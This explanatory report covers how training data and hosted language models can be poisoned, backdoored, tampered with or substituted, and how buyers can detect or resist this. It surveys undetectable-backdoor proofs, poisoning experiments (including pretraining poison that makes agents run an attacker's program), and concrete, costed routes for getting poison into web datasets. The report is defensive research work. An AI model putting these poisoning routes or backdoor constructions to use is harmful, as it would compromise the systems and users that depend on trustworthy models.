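# Protecting training data and detecting tampering or degradation in third-party AI systems

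## What can be altered between the training data and the user

A third-party AI system is one that an organisation uses but another organisation trained, hosts or supplies. Examples include a rented language model that a bank uses to sort its post, and hospital scheduling software that contains another organisation's model. What a model does depends mainly on its weights, the numbers learned in training, often many billions of them. The serving configuration is everything that shapes a hosted model's answers: the weights, the system prompt (standing instructions placed before each request), the filters, the sampling settings that control how much chance enters the choice of words, and the software and hardware that run the model.

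Many firms work on an AI system between the raw data and the answer a customer sees, and most of what they pass along is hard to inspect. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (Cesarano and Monperrus, 2026) calls scripts, prompt templates and configuration files "symbolic", because an engineer can read them and work out what they do. It calls weights, and everything developers derive from them, "trained", because nobody can infer their behaviour by looking at them. An engineer who compares two versions of a script can see which line changed, but comparing two sets of weights shows only that they differ and very little about what the difference will do. An alteration made early in the chain can therefore be almost impossible to see at the end.

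### Six words for what goes wrong

Suppose an energy supplier sends every customer complaint to a hosted model, which labels it urgent or routine.

Data poisoning means placing or altering training data so that the resulting model misbehaves. For example, someone might publish hundreds of web pages that treat a smell of gas as trivial and wait for a crawler to collect them. A backdoor is behaviour that stays hidden until a particular trigger appears. A model with a backdoor might label complaints correctly unless they contain a certain odd phrase, in which case it always answers "routine". An attacker can plant a backdoor through poisoned data or, if they have access to the weights, by editing them directly. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US standards institute NIST, calls the second method model poisoning.

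Tampering is an unauthorised change to data, weights or serving configuration. For example, an employee of the hosting company might secretly rewrite the system prompt so that complaints about one contractor never count as urgent. Poisoning can also be tampering, but someone who poisons training data by publishing misleading pages on their own website breaks no access rule.

Substitution means answering requests with a different model from the one named, usually to save money. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) gives examples in which a provider bills for a large model but runs a smaller one from the same family, or a heavily compressed copy, because it needs less computing.

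Drift is a change over time in the inputs, or in their relation to the right answers, that makes an unchanged model less accurate. For example, the energy supplier might start selling heat pumps when the model has seen few complaints about them. The US security agency NSA (2025) and its partners give a simpler example, a data field that switches from miles to kilometres.

Degradation is any fall in the quality of a deployed system's answers, whatever the cause. Poisoning, tampering, substitution and drift can all produce it, and so can an official update that makes the labels worse. A well-made backdoor produces no degradation that ordinary testing would reveal, because the tests don't include the trigger.

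### The sources

The Claude models of the US developer Anthropic are a convenient example because the company's public documents touch on nearly every stage. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports more than ten trillion tokens of text (a token is a word or part of one) and more than a billion images. The data comes from public collections such as Common Crawl, a repository of web pages, and from Anthropic's own crawler, which gathered pages between March 2024 and July 2026. Anthropic also used licensed collections, private datasets from other suppliers, conversations that users agreed to share, text generated by other models, and physical texts that it acquired.

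Who controls the content depends on the source. On the open web, it is whoever controls the page when the crawler visits, and control of a page can pass to someone else. Vassilev and colleagues describe an attack on datasets that consist of a list of web addresses. An attacker buys some of the domains on the list and replaces their content, so everyone who downloads the dataset afterwards gets the attacker's version. The person who compiled the list is not at fault and may never learn of the change.

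Suppliers of licensed or private data can alter it without malicious intent. As Cesarano and Monperrus point out, a vendor may revise its cleaning procedure, or a crawling service may change how it removes duplicates, without any version number to record the change. The new data then enters the next training run looking just like the old. No one can reconstruct the change later unless the pipeline recorded the state of the source when it collected the data.

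People who write or rate examples can also alter the training data. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, the company engages workers through data platforms to choose between answers, evaluate safety and attack the model in tests. Developers use such judgements in later rounds of training, where models learn how to respond to people, and a dishonest rater can poison that feedback much as a webmaster can poison a crawl. Even when raters are honest, the results change if the vendor rewrites their instructions or changes the rule for settling disagreements. Anyone who has an account and agrees to share their conversations can alter the data collected from users. Whoever controls a model that writes synthetic text can alter that text, which also carries the model's faults.

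The Opus 5 summary lists the categories of sources Anthropic used and names a few large sources. It describes the private datasets as "covering diverse domains and content types", so a buyer can't use it to check whether a particular supplier delivered what it should have.

### Cleaning, training and storage

Once the vendor has the data, the people who can alter it are mostly insiders. Anthropic removes duplicates and runs classifiers that filter the text. A badly set filter can discard a whole dialect or let through pages it should have blocked. Cesarano and Monperrus observe that changing a routing rule or a retry policy in the collection software can alter a dataset's make-up even when the sources and the training code stay the same. An employee with write access could also alter it deliberately. Some vendors use dataset-management tools that save each version as an immutable snapshot,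 so a later edit can be detected if somebody compares the snapshots.

Training usually has two phases. In pre-training, the model learns general patterns from the bulk of the data. In post-training, the developer shapes the model's behavior using far fewer, more carefully chosen examples. Many firms skip the expense of pre-training by starting from another firm's pre-trained model, and they inherit whatever is in it. Attackers can also target the training software. *Position* (Meiklejohn, Blauzvern and colleagues, 2025) lists several supply-chain risks of freely available models, including that a developer may train with a vulnerable version of a software framework and that an attacker may replace a finished model with malware. An outsider cannot check for tampering by repeating the training, because two runs on the same data do not normally produce identical weights, so a mismatch would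 not prove that anything had been altered.

The finished weights are stored in files, and anyone with permission to overwrite those files can change the model. Some file formats can also carry code that runs as soon as a user loads the model.

Volunteers or small firms that had no part in training a model often quantize its published weights, which means storing each weight with fewer bits so that the model fits on cheaper hardware. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, 2026) lists the factors that determine the resulting file: the original weights, the quantization recipe, a set of calibration statistics, the build of the conversion software, and extras such as the template that formats a conversation. A dishonest converter can insert a backdoor at this step, but two honest converters can also produce slightly different files just because they use different computers.

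### The serving configuration

Customers send requests to a hosted model at a network address called an endpoint, usually under a fixed model name. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026) lists many things the host can change behind that address: the weights, the tokenizer (which cuts text into tokens), the software that runs the model, quantization, caching, the sampling settings and the system prompt. Most such changes are maintenance. For example, an operator moves to faster software or adjusts a filter after complaints, and answers unintentionally shift a little.

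Fixed names hide these changes by design. *SLAI T-Rex* (2026) describes rules its team adopted for serving their own models, under which a served name identifies only the point of entry and a manifest stored beside the weights identifies the model. The host can therefore run several versions under one name and tell them apart, while the customer cannot because they don't have the manifest. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) documents that the same name at two hosts can refer to two different services, and *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) reports suspected changes over time behind individual endpoints.

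Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 have identical weights but behave differently, because Anthropic adds extra safeguards to Fable in areas such as biology and cybersecurity and relaxes some of them for vetted users of Mythos. With the earlier Fable 5, an older model, Opus 4.8, answered requests that triggered the cybersecurity safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 is dated 9 June, and its changelog entry for 11 June records that Anthropic had changed another safeguard, the one against using the model to develop rival frontier models, so that it also sent requests to an Opus model, while the product's name stayed the same. Anthropic published both the fallback and the revision, so customers could learn about them from the document. A host that rerouted requests in this way without disclosing it would be practising substitution.

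Many systems also fetch documents, such as web pages, manuals and a company's own files, while they compose an answer. Anyone who can edit those documents can steer the answer without access to the model, and Vassilev and colleagues count this as a separate attacker capability. Routine edits, such as an employee updating a manual, can also suddenly change a system's answers.

### Where the buyer stands

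What a buyer can check depends mostly on how it obtained the model. Some buyers download an open-weight model, whose weights are available to anyone, and run it themselves. They hold the files, so nobody outside the organisation can change the model afterwards without breaking in. They still know little about how the weights were produced, and if they downloaded a quantized copy, they depend on whoever quantized it as well as the original developer.

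Buyers who call a hosted model see only what they send and what comes back. The host can alter anything in between at any time.

A buyer of a finished product is one step further from the model. The seller of the complaint-sorting software writes its own prompts, adds its own filters and may switch model suppliers. Often the buyer cannot query the underlying model at all. The situation can be similar when one company supplies both the model and the product. Every enterprise customer of Anthropic can use Claude Security, a code scanner that runs on Mythos 5.1, but only vetted users may query Mythos 5.1 directly.

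| | Downloads the weights | Calls a hosted model | Buys a product with a model inside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | The developer's description; occasionally the data itself | The vendor's description | Whatever the seller passes on |
| Weights | The files themselves | Nothing | Nothing |
| Rest of the serving configuration | All of it, because the buyer sets it | The settings in the buyer's own requests | The options on the product's settings page |
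| Answers | Unlimited, with the model's internal probabilities | Text, and at some hosts probabilities | Text or actions, after the seller's prompts and filters |
| Who can change the system unasked | Nobody outside the buyer's organisation | The host | The seller and the model's host |

### Checks on files and checks on behaviour

The basic check on a file is a hash, a short value computed from the file that changes if any part of the file changes. The publisher posts the hash, and the downloader computes it again from their copy. If the two values do not match, the files differ. A digital signature also shows that the holder of a particular cryptographic key approved exactly that file. In the usual procedure, as *Sentry* (2025) explains, the signer computes the file's hash and then signs the hash with the key.

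Neither check can detect tampering that happened before publication. NCSC-NZ's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning*, guidance that New Zealand's cyber security centre released with agencies of seven other countries in March 2026, notes that a matching hash confirms only that a dataset is identical to the published original, which may already be poisoned. Liu and Tsai raise the same objection for models, since a dishonest converter can put a valid signature on a backdoored file.

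Attestation is a signed statement, often produced by special hardware, of which software or model a machine has loaded. It is meant to let customers check a machine they cannot access, by comparing the statement with the hash of the model they expect. If a host does not offer attestation, customers have to judge the model from its answers.

Testing whether a model has changed by examining its answers requires statistics, because most language models give varying replies to the same question. A test's false-alarm rate is how often it flags an unchanged model, and its power is how often it flags a changed one. A buyer who tests an endpoint daily at a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent should expect three or four alarms a year from a model that never changed. Lowering a test's false-alarm rate generally reduces its power, unless the buyer sends more queries.

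Partial substitution is harder to detect. *API-TAIL* (2026) models a dishonest host that sends each request to the cheaper model with probability ρ and otherwise uses the promised one. The chance that a test of N requests receives no substituted answers is then (1 − ρ)^N. With ρ at 5 per cent and 50 requests, that chance is about 8 per cent, and in those cases even a perfect test cannot detect the substitution. A test must also define what counts as unchanged. Two honest hosts may run the same model on different software, and a test that compares a host with a single reference copy can mistake that difference for fraud.

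Different kinds of study answer different questions about how well these defences work. A mathematical proof covers every system that meets its assumptions, but does not show whether a particular vendor's system meets them. In controlled experiments, researchers plant the poison or swap the model themselves, so they can count what a detector missed, but only for attacks they thought to try. Engineering tests show whether a signature scheme or a secure chip works and how much it slows the system down. Measurements of live services show what hosts actually do, but an outsider who detects a change often cannot learn its cause. Incident reports show that something can happen, but they are unreliable for estimating how often, since they include only what somebody noticed and chose to disclose. Documents, contracts and surveys record what organisations promise or say about themselves, and checking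 whether they do what they say requires one of the other kinds of evidence.

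## What can be proved about detecting poisoned data and backdoors

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that in some settings the buyer of a model can't detect a backdoor, however cleverly it tests, unless it can also break standard cryptography. The paper uses the example of a bank that hires an outside firm to train a model that approves or rejects loans. The model does well when the bank tests it on held-out applications. But the firm has kept a secret method for slightly changing any application, perhaps in the last few digits of the amount requested, so that the model approves it, and it sells this service to applicants.

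### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

In their definition, a backdoor consists of two procedures. The first trains a model and produces a secret key. The second uses the key to flip the model's answer on any input by changing that input slightly. The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient procedure can tell the resulting model from one trained without a backdoor, where "efficient" means roughly that the running time does not grow unmanageably with the size of the model. It is undetectable from queries if this holds for a tester who can only send inputs and read answers, and undetectable from the weights if it holds even for a tester who has the complete model.

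The first construction can backdoor any classifier, and the backdoor can't be detected by querying the model. It relies on digital signatures, which only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. The attacker adds a signature checker that runs alongside the original model and treats one part of each input as a message and another part as its signature. Ordinary inputs don't contain a valid signature, so the model answers as before. The key holder can write a valid signature into the unimportant digits of an input, and the checker then overrides the model's answer. A tester would have to forge a signature to find even one input on which the altered model differs from the original. The proof assumes only that one-way functions exist (functions that are easy to compute and hard to reverse), which most of cryptography also assumes.

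Watching somebody use this backdoor does not help an observer use it on a new input. Further training may not remove it. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues prove that an attacker can rewrite any network, adding one layer, so that gradient descent, the usual training method, leaves it unchanged. However, a tester who has the weights might notice the signature checker, because this construction does not hide it.

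Their second result covers testers who have the weights, but only for two simple kinds of network. Both have a single hidden layer, whose weights the trainer draws at random and leaves fixed while training the output layer. In the main version, each hidden unit computes the cosine of a random weighted sum of the inputs. The attacker trains honestly on the agreed data but draws the random weights from a rigged distribution, which looks like a normal distribution except along one secret direction. Adding the key to an input shifts every sum by about half a period of the cosine, which flips the sign of every hidden unit's output and so flips the network's answer. Telling the rigged weights from honest ones is as hard as certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) that also underlie post-quantum cryptography. The other version covers networks of ReLU units, which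 output zero when their sum is negative, and needs a different hardness assumption.

Because only the random numbers are rigged, a firm could prove that it ran the agreed algorithm on the agreed data and still deliver a backdoored model. To prevent this, the client would also have to supply the random numbers or check where they came from. That could work when the firm only rents out computing power, although producing such a proof takes considerably more work than the training itself. It doesn't help a client who is paying for the firm's expertise, because there is no agreed algorithm to check against.

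The lattice construction has two weaknesses as an attack. Anyone who sees an input before and after the change can recover the key by subtracting one from the other. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) add in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* that someone without the key can efficiently find more effective manipulations than the key provides, so the backdoor gives its owner no special power.

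Modern language models have many layers, and developers train nearly all of them. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) names this as the main limit of the 2022 result on weights, which needs a single layer and a known random distribution to compare it with. Several researchers have tried to go further:

- *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) extends the result to arbitrary networks and to language models, but only if honest vendors also scramble their finished models with a cryptographic technique that remains impractical.
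- Bogdanov and colleagues cover deep networks, and their backdoor is almost undetectable even to a tester with unlimited computing power. The first layer must be a fixed random matrix that compresses the input, the later layers must roughly preserve distances, and the inputs must be whole numbers. Their backdoor also does something different: it makes two very different inputs produce nearly the same output.
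- Collins, Cumberland and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features*, built the 2022 cosine version with ordinary numerical software, and their statistical tests found no difference from clean models.

The signature result implies that a buyer who calls a hosted model cannot rule out such a backdoor with any practical number of queries. For a buyer who downloads the weights of an ordinary language model, these theorems leave open whether inspecting the weights can reveal a backdoor.

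The theorems also concern a dishonest trainer, who has far more control over the model than someone who only plants misleading web pages. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues expected that backdoors made by poisoning data would probably leave detectable traces.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

A buyer who can't detect a backdoor may still be able to disable it. One method in the 2022 paper is to run the model on several copies of each input, each with different random noise added, and average the answers. This defeats any backdoor whose changes to the input are much smaller than the noise. But more noise makes the model less accurate, and an attacker who knows the noise level can prepare a backdoor that uses larger changes.

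Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, found a defence that does not depend on the size of the change. They compare it to washing one's hands, which removes germs whether or not anyone has seen them. Their introductory example is a program P that adds and subtracts correctly except on 15 per cent of inputs, scattered at random. To compute x + y safely, the user picks a random number u, uses P to compute x + u and y − u, and then uses P to add the two results, which cancels u. Each of the three calls has about a 15 per cent chance of failing, even if whoever planted the errors chose x and y, because they cannot predict u. The result is therefore wrong at most about 45 per cent of the time, and repeating the procedure with fresh values of u and taking the majority answer makes an error very unlikely.

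The same trick works on a model if the correct answers follow a simple enough pattern, such as lying close to a linear function of the inputs. To get a safe answer for a suspicious input, the defender picks two random points on a straight line through it, queries the model at both, and extrapolates along the line. The defender repeats this many times and takes the median. This requires only query access, and the number of queries does not grow with the number of input variables, so it takes far less computation than training a new model. However, the method loses accuracy, and in the basic version the error can grow in proportion to the number of variables.

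Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues prove similar results for polynomials and for a class of functions that includes shallow decision trees. The model must also be accurate on average, which a defender can check with a sample of correctly labelled cases. The defender has to take on trust that the real-world pattern the model is meant to predict has this kind of structure, and they show that no such method can work without some assumption of this kind. A credit score, for example, might be nearly linear in a few variables. Nobody has shown that good answers to written questions have any comparable structure, so the method is still only an idea for language models.

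### Training many models and taking a vote

Other proofs assume that the trainer is honest but the data may be poisoned. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) splits the training data into k separate parts, trains one model on each part, and decides every answer by a vote among the models. A fixed rule assigns each item to a part based only on the item itself, so an attacker who adds one item cannot change which parts the others go to.

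Suppose a of the models vote for the winning answer and b vote for the runner-up. Each poisoned item enters only one part of the data, so it affects only one model. At worst, that model switches its vote from the winner to the runner-up, which shrinks the margin a − b by two. After r poisoned items, the margin has shrunk by at most 2r, and by less if several of them land in the same part. The answer is therefore guaranteed not to change as long as a − b > 2r.

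The proof does not depend on the attacker's skill or on the data being clean to begin with. If the training set already contains r poisoned items, the same inequality shows that removing them would not have changed the answer. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) notes that the guarantee also covers backdoors with triggers, provided that the trigger has no effect on a model trained on clean data.

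In the experiments of *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor. To guarantee that adding that many items can't change an answer, the margin must exceed 500 votes. The margin can't be larger than the number of models, so the vote needs at least 501 models, all in agreement, or 500 if the tie-breaking rule favours the original answer. If one model in ten votes for the runner-up, the vote needs about 630. These figures are for added items. Levine and Feizi count an altered item as two changes, a deletion and an insertion, because the new version may belong to a different part.

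Each model also learns from much less data. The results of Levine and Feizi on 60,000 images of handwritten digits and 50,000 small photographs show what this costs:

| Images | Models voting | Accuracy of one model | Accuracy of the vote | Insertions or deletions that at least half of the test images withstand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 1,200 | 77.0% | 95.9% | 448 |
| Digits | 3,000 | 49.5% | 93.4% | 509 |
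| Photographs | 50 | 56.4% | 70.2% | 9 |
| Photographs | 250 | 35.2% | 55.7% | 5 |
| Photographs | 1,000 | 23.2% | 44.5% | None |

Digits are so easy to recognise that even poor models can reach the right answer by voting. With photographs, adding models past a certain point weakens the guarantee, because the individual models become too inaccurate to agree.

These drawbacks are why developers do not pretrain frontier models this way. Splitting ten trillion tokens among 501 models would leave each with about 20 billion, making it far weaker than a single model trained on everything. The total amount of training need not rise, since each model reads only its own share, but the host would have to run all 501 models to produce each token of an answer.

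Fine-tuning, in which a developer adjusts an existing model with a small dataset, is more promising. Ghitu and Wicker (2026), in *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, divided 50,000 examples of software-tool use into 500 parts, fine-tuned a copy of a one-billion-parameter language model on each, and had the copies vote on which tool to call. For the median test request, an attacker would have to poison at least 249 examples to make the system call a different tool (the theoretical maximum is 250). The vote was correct 67 per cent of the time, compared with 40 per cent for the model before fine-tuning. On a single graphics processor, a reply took 150 seconds instead of 0.3, though a host with enough processors could run the copies in parallel. The guarantee covers only the fine-tuning data. All the copies started from the same pretrained model, so a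 backdoor planted during pretraining could influence every vote.

The counting argument is also very cautious, since it assumes that one bad item can completely control a model. Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning*, calculated how many wrong labels each model could withstand. On the same photographs, 10 models with this information tolerated a median of 26.5 per cent more wrong labels than 1,000 models without it. But the calculation applies only to extremely wide networks and to attackers who change only labels.

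Defences against arbitrary poisoning may have little room left to improve. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) strengthens the guarantee by training several models on each item. According to *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022), if its unproved conjecture is true, voting schemes of this kind are already within a constant factor of the best possible defence, as long as the individual models learn as much as possible from little data.

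A buyer can apply the method to models it fine-tunes itself. If a vendor claims to have used it, the buyer can't confirm from the answers that the vendor kept the parts separate.

### How damage grows with the share of poison

A vendor might hope to notice poisoning because it makes the model worse. In *A Solvable Theory of Pre-Training Data Poisoning*, Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) studied how this damage grows with ε, the poisoned fraction of the pretraining data. They measured the damage Δ as the relative increase in perplexity on clean text, compared with a model of the same design and training length trained only on clean data. Perplexity is lower when a model predicts text better. In their experiments, Δ roughly followed a power law, Δ ≈ Cε^a, with a non-integer exponent a.

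That is surprising, because a should be 2 in a smooth model. Training on clean data brings the model to a point where its error is at a minimum. A little poison moves the model away from that point by a distance proportional to ε, and near a smooth minimum the error grows with the square of the distance. Halder and colleagues prove this in general and conclude that a fractional exponent requires some source of roughness.

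They find one in data where rare, extreme examples carry much of the information. Their solvable model is a form of linear regression in which the size U of a clean example exceeds t with probability t^(−q), so a smaller q means more extreme examples. The learner caps the influence of each example at a level τ. A high cap preserves the rare informative examples but also lets poisoned ones pull harder, so there is a best value in between. The exponent at that best value depends on how much data the learner has for each parameter:

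- **Scarce data.** When the number of examples per parameter stays fixed as ε shrinks, the damage is roughly τ^(−q) + ετ², ignoring constants. The best cap gives a = q/(q + 2). Few parameters meet a poisoned example, but those that do have too little clean data to outweigh it.
- **Ample data.** When the number of examples per parameter becomes very large first, the damage is roughly (τ^(−(q−1)) + ετ)², and a = 2 − 2/q. Every parameter receives some poison, heavily diluted by clean data.

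With q = 2, the exponent is 1/2 when data are scarce and 1 when they are ample. Removing 99 per cent of the poison would then reduce the damage by a factor of 10 or 100 respectively, compared with 10,000 in the smooth case. Cleaning can therefore achieve much less than a smooth theory would suggest. Simulations of the regression model matched both formulas for q between 1.5 and 4.

The check on language models is less direct. Halder and colleagues pretrained models in the style of OLMo, an open family of language models, at several poison rates. The power law fitted the results approximately, but the exponent drifted during training and was higher in larger models. They connect this to the theory by arguing that stopping training after a finite time acts like the cap, because it leaves some directions in weight space barely learned. The argument requires a great many such directions, and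 measurements on a 168-million-parameter model were consistent with that. The link still depends on assumptions they leave open, and they warn that the law may not hold at very low poison rates.

A targeted attacker would work at those rates. If the 250 documents had 1,000 tokens each, they would make up one part in 40 million of a ten-trillion-token dataset. The theory describes average quality on clean text and does not cover whether a trigger works. Measuring Δ also requires a clean twin. A buyer never has one, and a vendor would have to pretrain one separately on data it already knew to be clean.

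### Questions that need other evidence

No theorem establishes how often anyone poisons a dataset or plants a backdoor, and the value of a guarantee depends on what attackers do in practice. Protection against 249 poisoned examples is very useful if attackers usually insert 50, but of little use if they insert 5,000. The impossibility results concern the most capable attackers. They show that no query-based test can catch every backdoor, but a practical scanner might still catch nearly all attackers who copy a published method and know no cryptography.

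## Experiments on poisoning training data and filtering it

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, October 2025) reported that planting a simple backdoor during pretraining takes about the same number of poisoned documents whether the model is small or large. Earlier researchers had usually assumed that the attacker controls a fixed percentage of the training data, which for a large model would mean an implausible amount of poisoned text.

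### How many documents a backdoor needs

The team trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. It trained every size on about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule of thumb for using training compute well, and also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount. The datasets ranged from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. The team mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each dataset at random positions. It trained three models for each of the 24 combinations, for a total of 72.

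Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then random tokens, so that the model would learn to write gibberish after the trigger. The team compared the perplexity of the model's writing with and without the trigger, and counted an increase of 50 as a working backdoor. Models of every size finished with an increase of more than 200 when the team used 250 poisoned documents, but the attack failed with 100.

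The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contain about 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016 per cent of the largest dataset. In the 600-million-parameter model's standard dataset of 12 billion tokens, the same documents made up 0.0035 per cent, a share more than 20 times larger, yet the backdoor was about equally effective. Larger models learn more from each example, which may be why the extra clean text did not weaken the backdoor.

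Souly and colleagues found the same pattern with a backdoor that makes a model switch from English to German. They resumed training Pythia, an open model whose developers published its intermediate versions, and varied the poisoned share of the data from 0.1 to 5 per cent. The attack's success depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen. Putting many of them in a single training step made them less effective, perhaps because the model needs a certain number of separate updates to learn the behaviour.

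Fine-tuning experiments gave similar results. The team trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Meta, to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them. Raising the total number of examples from 1,000 to 100,000 barely changed how many poisoned ones the attack needed. The team also used OpenAI's public fine-tuning service to plant the language switch in GPT-3.5 Turbo. Between 50 and 90 poisoned examples were enough for a success rate above 80 per cent, whether the dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples.

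Further training on clean data weakened the backdoors. In Pythia, the backdoor faded slowly, at a rate that depended on how the team had mixed in the poison. In Llama, when all the poison came at the start, about 100,000 clean examples brought the attack's success rate close to zero. The team also imitated alignment training by training the models on German questions with English answers. This nearly eliminated the backdoor in Pythia, and 50 to 100 such examples greatly reduced it in GPT-3.5 Turbo. But the team knew exactly which behaviour to correct, and a vendor who doesn't know what an attacker planted can't choose corrective examples as precisely.

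The 72 large runs tested only the gibberish backdoor. They ended after pretraining, whereas a commercial model goes through several rounds of post-training. The team also put the poisoned data directly into the dataset, so it never had to get past a filter. Anthropic, which took part in the study, limits the finding to simple backdoors that trigger low-stakes behaviour.

### Harder behaviours and full training pipelines

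Experiments from 2026 support the idea that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their percentage, but they also show that 250 is not a general threshold. *SilentCall* (2026) tested a backdoor in an agent, a model that acts by using software tools. The trigger made the agent call a tool it should not have. Across 161 fine-tuning runs on the four-billion-parameter model Qwen3-4B, the poisoned share of the data did not predict whether the backdoor worked. The backdoor never took hold with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when those 750 made up 49 per cent of the data, and it became common at about 1,000. Clean examples kept the backdoor hidden, and when poisoned examples outnumbered them, the agent also misbehaved without the trigger.

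Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested whether the effects of poisoned pretraining data survive post-training. They poisoned only the pretraining data, to make models run an attacker's program on the user's machine, then put each model through three stages of clean post-training to make it a command-line agent. In their main experiments, poison made up 0.1 per cent of 100 billion tokens, or roughly 500,000 documents. When the trigger was an ordinary kind of file path, the four-billion-parameter agent ran the program in about half of all single attempts, and did so at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7 per cent of test requests. When the trigger was a rare string inserted into an unrelated task, it did so at least once in 32 attempts on only 10.5 per cent of requests.

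They also tried 2,500 documents, which contain about as much text as the 250 in the earlier study. For 1.4 per cent of requests, the agent obeyed at least once in 32 attempts. This was a single run with the rare string, and they did not test the more effective trigger with that many documents. Even so, it seems to take much more poison to train in a harmful action that survives post-training than to make a model produce gibberish, at least if the attack is to work reliably. A figure of 1.4 per cent may still be enough for an attacker who can try thousands of times.

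Researchers disagree about whether larger models are easier or harder to clean up. In the experiments of Hu and colleagues, success with the file path rose from 13.1 per cent in the smallest model to 51.9 and then 92.7 per cent in the larger ones. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, found the reverse for a different kind of poison, text that favours one company over a competitor. It shifted the preferences of all their models by about 19 to 21 percentage points before post-training, but afterwards the shift was 7.4 points in a model with 65 million parameters and 2.6 points in one with 1.3 billion. A general opinion may be easier to overwrite than a rule that applies only in rare circumstances, because ordinary training examples seldom involve the rule. All these models are far smaller than commercial ones, so either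 trend might not hold at full scale.

### How poison gets into public datasets

An attacker also has to get the documents into the dataset. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) studied two ways to do this that exploit when somebody copies a page.

An attacker can poison a dataset by buying lapsed domains from its list of web addresses and replacing their content. Carlini and colleagues checked ten image collections whose compilers publish only such a list, since storing the images would be expensive and might infringe copyright. For $60 they could have taken control of 0.01 per cent of LAION-400M or COYO-700M, which each contain hundreds of millions of images. They bought a few domains for each dataset, served only error messages and counted the requests. Over six months they saw more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have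 poisoned.

To see what such an attacker might achieve, they replaced 1,000 of LAION's 400 million images in a private copy and trained a model on it. The model misidentified the targeted picture in 60 per cent of trials. They also searched two of the collections for signs that anyone had already tried this, and found none.

The other route is to edit Wikipedia articles just before they are copied. Developers usually train on snapshots of the whole encyclopedia, which Wikipedia produces twice a month. Volunteers often undo vandalism within minutes, but if an article is copied before then, the snapshot keeps the bad edit permanently. Carlini and colleagues estimated that the copying process was predictable enough for attackers to get well-timed edits to 6.5 per cent of English articles into a snapshot. They based this on records of past edits, without making any themselves, and expected bans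 and limits on editing to reduce the figure in practice. Many smaller language editions were more exposed.

After the team's warnings, the maintainers of six of the datasets added hashes of their images, and the team gave the most popular download tool an option to check them. But three large datasets released after the first version of the paper had no hashes.

An attacker who can't predict the timing could instead post comments on thousands of websites. Graf and colleagues tested this on the open data pipeline behind the Dolma 3 dataset. They took 181,857 pages from a public web crawl, replaced existing comments with poisoned text in their own copies, and counted how many of the poisoned comments made it through the pipeline. They estimated that an attempt to post on a random page has a 0.13 per cent chance of ending up in the training data. At that rate, an attacker would have to try about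 190,000 pages (250 / 0.0013) to place 250 documents, which is feasible with automated posting. Poisoned advertisements failed completely, because the crawler saves a page before its advertisements load.

### False medical claims

Poisoned training data can also make a model produce misinformation without a trigger. *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025), published in *Nature Medicine*, simulated an attack on The Pile, a public collection of training text, by replacing 0.001 per cent of the training tokens with false medical claims. According to NYU Langone, a New York hospital group whose researchers took part, this significantly raised the risk of medical harm. That share is about six times what the 250 documents made up in the 13-billion-parameter model's training data, but the two results are hard to compare because false claims compete with all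 the correct text on the same subject.

The amount of correct text that false pages compete with varies a lot by topic. Most of the medical terms in The Pile come from PubMed's research articles and abstracts. The study's supplement lists depression, strokes and blood pressure among the most common subjects and specific medicines among the rarest. A few false pages about an obscure medicine might therefore have little correct text to compete with.

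The researchers' defence checks the model's answers without changing the training data. It compares the claims in each answer with a knowledge graph, a database of accepted relationships such as which drug treats which disease. *Don't Trust Doctor LLM*, a press report, says the defence catches about 90% of harmful content. A hospital that buys a model could run such a check without the vendor's help. The method is less suited to fields without a comparable database, and it may also flag true claims too new to be in the graph.

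### A register of sources and frozen copies

The vendor's defences start at data collection, with a register of sources that records where each document came from, when the vendor collected it and who could write to it. The register is meant to help the vendor keep out material that strangers can edit, and find and remove everything from a source that later turns out to be bad. None of these experiments compared a model trained with a register to one trained without it.

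Graf and colleagues suggest that a vendor could strip comments from pages, give less weight to sites where anybody can post without logging in, or compare two crawls of the same page and flag text that visitors added in between. They did not test these ideas, but their figures suggest that stripping comments would remove little data, since they detected comments on only 3.4 per cent of pages. Stripping comments would not stop an attacker who publishes their own pages.

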